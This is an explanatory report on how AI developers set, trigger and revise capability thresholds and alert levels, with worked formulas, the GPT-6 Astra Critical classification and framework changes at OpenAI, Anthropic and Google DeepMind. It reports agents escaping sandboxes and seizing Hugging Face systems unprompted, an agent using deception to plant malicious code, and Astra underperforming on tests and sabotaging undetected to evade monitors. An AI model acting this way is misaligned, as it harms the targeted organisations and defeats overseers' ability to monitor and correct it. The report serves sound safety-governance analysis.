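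A developer has the best access to the evidence and the most to gain from restarting. One remedy is to let a safety team veto a restart that the research team wants, and to have outsiders repeat the decisive test. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to require embedded assessors, who are independent experts with the same access as employees.

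Outside judges also need good tests. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal the behaviour behind its 2026 incidents. It has since added tests aimed at that behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution. Passing the old audits is therefore little reason to lift a restriction, and even the new tests mainly cover failures that Anthropic already knows about.

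Some newer restrictions set a minimum time as well as a condition. On 30 November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. It said no incident had caused the delay, and that it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. UNN reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait is easy for outsiders to verify and guarantees some time for testing, but the end of the wait isn't evidence that a model is safe. An evaluation like METR's also takes at least one to two weeks, so a 14-day wait leaves little time afterwards.

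OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed agreeing on the condition for lifting a restriction before imposing it. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that laboratories would set a common capability ceiling and agree on what they must demonstrate about monitoring before anyone exceeds it. No company had adopted the idea as a rule when he published it in November. One measure he suggests is how well a model predicts the next token of a text. However, laboratories use different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing that score. An agent's score could therefore stay below the ceiling while the agent became more capable, so Pachocki recommends combining several measures.

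## Revising capability thresholds

When evaluators confirm an overshoot, the developer has to decide whether to change the level it assigned to the model or the threshold itself, since either may be wrong. Revising the threshold can correct mistakes made when it was set, but revising it after every surprise would prevent it from protecting anyone.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a capability threshold works. OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then works out what a model would need to be able to do for that harm to occur, and that ability becomes the threshold. Automated tests measure rough proxies for the ability. Each test has an "indicative threshold",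 a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or requests a deeper study. The group then recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The Framework has two levels for each kind of danger. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI needs safeguards while developing the model, whether or not it plans to release it.

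A risk threshold limits expected harm instead of ability. Suppose $N$ is the number of attempts at some harmful act each year, $H$ is the damage from a success, and $p(C, s)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds when a model has capability $C$ and the safeguards are $s$. The expected harm is

$$R = N \times p(C, s) \times H$$

If $R_{\max}$ is the most harm that people will accept, the capability threshold is the value of $C$ at which $R$ reaches $R_{\max}$. With 20 attempts a year, a billion dollars of damage per success and an acceptable loss of 100 million dollars a year, the threshold is the capability at which 0.5 per cent of attempts succeed. If agents start making attempts that nobody asked for and $N$ rises to 200, the threshold falls to the capability at which 0.05 per cent succeed. The old threshold is now too high, even though nobody misjudged how capable the models were.

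Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test what a model does, whereas $N$ and $H$ are largely guesswork. But every capability threshold depends on a view about risk, and developers often leave that view vague. OpenAI specifies how bad a severe harm is but not how likely it is allowed to be. It says only that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the forum LessWrong, also argues that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the document isn't much of a commitment.

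### What an overshoot can reveal

| Conclusion | Evidence for it | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| The developer put the model at the wrong level | A better measurement puts the model above the existing threshold | The model's classification |
| The alert level left too little time | The model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready | The alert level, the testing interval or the preparation time |
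| The definition misses a route to harm | A model below the threshold causes or nearly causes the harm | The definition of the threshold |

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a time horizon of 16 hours and measures its latest model at 10 hours. A second team then uses a better harness and measures the same model at 20 hours. The model was above the threshold all along, so the developer should reclassify it and leave the threshold at 16. Lowering the threshold to 8 hours would bring in safeguards sooner, but the developer would still be using the weaker harness, so its next measurement could also be too low.

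Now suppose the measurements were sound, but the model went from 10 to 16 hours in two months while the new safeguards needed four months. The threshold may still be in the right place, but the warning came too late, so the developer should start preparing earlier or test more often.

But if an agent with a 6-hour horizon did serious damage by working with hundreds of copies of itself, neither remedy would be enough. Measuring single agents more accurately would still give 6 hours. The developer would have to rewrite the threshold to cover groups of agents. A single incident can support more than one of these conclusions and so require more than one fix.

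### Setting an alert level

An alert level is set below a capability threshold and triggers closer testing or preparation. Its position depends on the doubling time $d$, the time $t$ between tests, and the time $L$ needed to prepare safeguards.

Let $C$ be the threshold and $A$ the alert level. In the worst case, a model is just below $A$ on the day of a test, so nobody acts. By the next test, ability has grown to $A \times 2^{t/d}$. Preparation starts then, and when it ends $L$ months later ability has reached $A \times 2^{(t+L)/d}$. The safeguards are ready in time only if this is no higher than $C$, so the highest safe alert level is

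$$A = \frac{C}{2^{(t+L)/d}}$$

If tests are three months apart and preparation takes three months, the alert level is 59 per cent of the threshold when ability doubles every 8 months, and 35 per cent when it doubles every 4. For a 16-hour threshold, the alert levels are about 9.5 and 5.7 hours.

| Months between tests | Months to prepare | Alert level, doubling every 8 months | Alert level, doubling every 4 months |
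|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 59% | 35% |
| 6 | 3 | 46% | 21% |
| 6 | 6 | 35% | 13% |

Rearranging the formula gives the preparation time that an existing alert level guarantees:

$$L = d \log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{A}\right) - t$$

An alert level of 59 per cent guarantees three months' warning if ability doubles every 8 months. If it doubles every 4, the same level guarantees none, because a model can go from just under the alert level to the threshold between two tests. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from 8 months to 4.7 within three months, so a developer that set its alert levels by the older estimate would have needed to recalculate them.

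The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly at a known rate and that the threshold can be expressed on a scale where doubling means something, such as a time horizon. It also assumes that tests bring out everything the model can do and give results at once, and that staff begin preparing immediately and finish on schedule. An evaluation that takes two weeks adds half a month to $t + L$. Jumps are a more serious problem, since a new model can land well above the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did. A margin of $m$ doublings allows for jumps and measurement errors:

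$$A = \frac{C}{2^{(t+L)/d\,+\,m}}$$

Each doubling added to the margin halves the alert level. A margin is a poor substitute for good testing. AISI gained about 2.8 doublings by giving agents larger token budgets. A developer that tested with the small budget and covered the difference with a margin would have to set its alert at about 5 per cent of the threshold, assuming a 4-month doubling time and the same three-month intervals. Most new models would trigger it, and staff might stop taking it seriously.

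In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds on its tests to flag models that might reach one of those levels before the next round of testing. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a cybersecurity level but not the level itself, and the company responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

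### Precursor capabilities

Evaluators can also set alerts on precursors, the component skills that a dangerous ability requires. This is useful when the ability involves many steps. If an attack takes ten independent steps and an agent has the same chance of completing each one, its chance of completing the whole attack stays low until its chance at each step is high, then rises steeply.

| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
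|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A team that tests only complete attacks will see almost no successes while the agent's success rate at each step rises from 50 to 70 per cent. Even at 80 per cent per step, ten attempts at the whole attack would all fail about a third of the time. Testing the steps separately would show the improvement much earlier.

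OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement show why the choice of indicator matters. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, which it calls a leading indicator, or if it cuts the time for a generation of model improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks, and sustains this for several months. The speed-up is a lagging indicator. After three months at that pace, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations of models, so it could confirm that the threshold had been crossed but would be too late to prepare. The High level, roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable research assistant, works better as an alert. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on its safety research and security by the time a model reaches it.

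Some precursors are skills that weaken safeguards. OpenAI lists several of these as "Research Categories", which it studies without giving them full thresholds. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. Undermining Safeguards covers deception, sabotage, and collusion with the systems that oversee a model. If a model is already High or Critical in cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement, OpenAI must account for these abilities when it argues that its safeguards are adequate. There is a good case for giving Long-range Autonomy its own threshold, because hundreds of agents have already worked for days without human direction in an attack.

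Precursor tests can also fail, because they rely on evaluators having listed the right steps and on an agent needing all of them. OpenAI's agents could skip steps that another agent had already solved, and an agent may find a route that nobody broke down into steps. Good precursor scores are therefore a stronger reason to increase scrutiny than poor scores are to reduce it.

### How Astra became a Critical model

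GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classified as Critical for cybersecurity. Under the Framework, a model is Critical if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

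OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the previous night, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. The company began applying stricter controls anyway.

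It made the classification on 1 September, 25 days later. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. The test cannot measure ability beyond a perfect score, and leaked answers may have inflated the result. The expert-led assessments are better evidence. In them, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into complete attacks. In the browser, it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

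The definition requires success against "many" systems, and the published examples come from a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that these don't amount to "many". To its credit, OpenAI read its own rule strictly, although outsiders can't tell how much unpublished evidence it had.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the classification. The Framework allows this, because reaching a threshold triggers safeguards and doesn't prohibit release. By default, the public version limits what users can do with its hacking skills. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work, and a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was due to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run Astra with tools.

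Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to get around the model's refusals, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a user tried ten such prompts and each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, at least one would work about 59 per cent of the time. Much of the protection therefore has to come from other safeguards, including classifiers and account monitoring.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra arrived first. This overshot an implicit timetable, although OpenAI had published no numerical forecast for Astra. OpenAI's guidance for a Critical cyber model was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the Framework contains no such standard. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and continued smaller-scale work under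 stricter controls. Whether this complied with the guidance depends on whether the security requirements it adopted in August count as the missing standard.

### The models in the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents that took part ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a level for the research model by name. Its August announcement described "previous models, including GPT-5.6-Sol" as High, but those may or may not include the research model. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not given the research model that label.

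There is a reasonable argument that this incident should have counted as crossing OpenAI's threshold. The agents used unknown flaws to escape their sandboxes and then took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody had given them that goal, even in the general terms that OpenAI's definition allows. If Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target, the agents seem to have come close to carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish.

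But the incident doesn't settle the classification. The agents got part of the way with login credentials that users had accidentally exposed, so the target may not have been as hard to enter as the definition requires. OpenAI's other test requires exploits in many critical systems, which one attack can't demonstrate. The agents also pooled their work, and METR thought the group had probably achieved more than any one agent could have alone. A model that is High when it works alone can therefore act like a Critical one in a group. OpenAI's definition refers to "a tool-augmented model" and doesn't specify how many copies may work together.

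OpenAI could test the research model under the same conditions as Astra, first alone and then in groups that can share their discoveries. If a single agent met the definition, the old classification was wrong. If only a group did, the definition needs to include groups.

The incident also exposed a gap between the levels and the safeguards attached to them. For a High cyber model, OpenAI required protection against misaligned behaviour in "large-scale internal deployment", but it is unclear whether a cyber evaluation with 1,200 agents counts as deployment. OpenAI did not monitor every run that used tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, a higher level would have helped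 only if it had also extended those safeguards to evaluations.

OpenAI has since made that change. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

### Classifying a model before the evidence is complete

A developer that acts when it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold bases its decision on the upper end of an estimate. Suppose the threshold is a 16-hour horizon, and evaluators measure 8 hours with a confidence interval from 3 to 20. A developer that waits for proof would do nothing yet, because the best estimate is well below the threshold. A cautious developer would treat the model as though it had crossed, because the interval includes the threshold.

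Developers had done this before Astra. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Those safeguards are designed for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI outlined stronger safeguards, wider testing and more work with outside experts. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

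| Date | Model | Level | What the developer had concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | The model might need these safeguards |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's upcoming models | High, biology | They were approaching the level |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | OpenAI would treat the model as High |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule the level out |

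Astra's case differs because OpenAI continued testing and had a firm answer within a month, whereas a developer can leave a model under a precautionary label indefinitely. The early decision also gave OpenAI several weeks to strengthen safeguards before it was certain it needed them.

There had been earlier warnings. *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that OpenAI's models went from 27 to 76 per cent on a set of hacking challenges between August and November 2025, and that the company warned that upcoming models might reach the High level. OpenAI treated a model as High in February and designated Astra Critical about seven months later. That would be enough time for many preparations, including writing down what a Critical model requires.

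Precautionary classification gives developers a reason to measure well. A team with a vague estimate has a wide interval, so its model gets the stricter label until the team narrows the interval. But if tests can no longer rule out anything, every new model will get the label, and it will no longer distinguish the most dangerous models from the rest. Precautionary classification also makes users lose access to abilities that may be harmless. A developer can reduce both problems by stating which result would lead it to remove the label and setting a date for getting that result.

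### Changes to the developers' frameworks

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current Framework, covering both training and deployment.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November, but it had published several pieces of what one might contain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and mentions a framework in progress that would codify this requirement. The November account of stage-by-stage reviews adds detail. These documents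 describe what OpenAI does, but they don't replace the definitions of High and Critical or supply a published Critical standard. It is difficult for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI is following its own rules, because the rules and the descriptions of its practice are now in separate documents.

The Preparedness Framework also has legal importance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The company described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

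Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy used to set capability levels and the safeguards each one required, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that general obligation to pause.

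Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, now begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review. The ASLs have moved to an appendix. A risk report can address routes to harm that no threshold covers, which is useful after a surprise. But outsiders can hold the company to a risk report less easily than to a rule that sets a required response to a specific ability.

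Google DeepMind broadened the range of abilities it considered in the September 2025 version of its framework. It added harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and discussed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from its Framework in its 2025 revision because the risk didn't fit its criteria, and it now handles persuasion through other policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing and cited an evaluation by OpenAI's own model o3, which recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category.

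AISI's July incident is relevant to that dispute because the agent combined hacking with deception in its failed attempt to plant malicious code. OpenAI covers this combination only in its research category for long-range autonomy, which includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". A hacking threshold that excludes the ability to deceive people could miss this route to harm.

### Should developers fix thresholds in advance?

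Gekker and colleagues advise agreeing on thresholds before testing, which is a serious objection to revising them after an overshoot. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to find that it falls just short of a threshold, and terms such as "hardened", "critical" and "many" can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a threshold has five defensible readings, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of putting the model below it. The chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97 per cent. Real readings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer that chooses its reading after seeing the results will usually find one that puts the model below the threshold.

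The best approach is for the developer to apply the old threshold as written to the current model, publish the result, and only then revise the threshold for future models. A stricter threshold can take effect immediately, because it doesn't exempt the current model from any requirement.

Keeping a threshold fixed forever isn't safe either, because it rests on assumptions about who will attack, how well others defend themselves and how people will run the model. When those change, the same threshold allows a different amount of harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a related point about law, arguing that policy should develop iteratively, with rules that become stronger as capabilities grow.

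Some parts of a threshold, such as the baseline for comparison, should stay fixed through every revision. In its definition of High for biology, OpenAI compares what a novice can do using the model with what the same person could do using the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline prevents standards from slipping gradually. If each new model gave 10 per cent more help than the one before, none would look much more dangerous than its predecessor, but after ten such increases the models would give about 2.6 times as much help.

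### When revision loosens the rules

Revision can also weaken a commitment, as it did in 2026 when Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause in certain circumstances. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

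That defence is a better reply to the charge of breaking a promise than to the worry about safety. If a developer can withdraw a rule when it becomes burdensome, the rule gives the least protection when it is most needed. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and in November it postponed training its next model although no incident had forced it to. But outsiders can't base plans on a pause that depends on the company's judgement at the time.

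Loosening a threshold can still be right if evaluators learn that an ability is less dangerous than they thought, for example because attacks that work in a simulation fail against people who are watching for them. A policy that could only become stricter would keep every early restriction that turned out to be unnecessary, and some of the harm would fall on defenders.

If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's written policy allows it to reduce its own requirements for that kind of capability. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions prevent an unannounced change, but they are weaker against a gradual decline across the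 industry, since each company could relax its safeguards a little after another did and still have stronger ones than that company.

Publishing changes makes such a decline easier to see. Anthropic keeps a public log of its revisions. California's law still allows large developers to loosen their safety frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Independent review would help more if it covered capability classifications. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get deep access to OpenAI's models and internal systems. Their projects concern alignment, monitoring and the analysis of models during training. As ITPro describes them, none of the projects reviews whether OpenAI has assigned its models the right capability level or has good reasons when it revises a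 threshold.

### Common thresholds

A company is less likely to loosen its rules under competitive pressure if its competitors have the same ones. In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common rules that would require developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

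OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Astra shows why, because it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. In the risk formula, this means the safeguards $s$ can get weaker as $C$ rises, so a threshold set by assuming they stay equally effective will be too high.

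To measure progress towards the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, its perplexity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress, although this information is commercially sensitive.

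Perplexity is useful as a common yardstick because a developer can't easily dispute its meaning once the result is known. But it measures the model, not the agent built around it. For example, the two harness settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score didn't change its ability to predict text. If regulators relied on perplexity alone, they would miss an overshoot caused by a better harness, a larger budget or cooperation between agents. Thresholds for agents therefore also need tests of complete agents, repeated when the harness changes.
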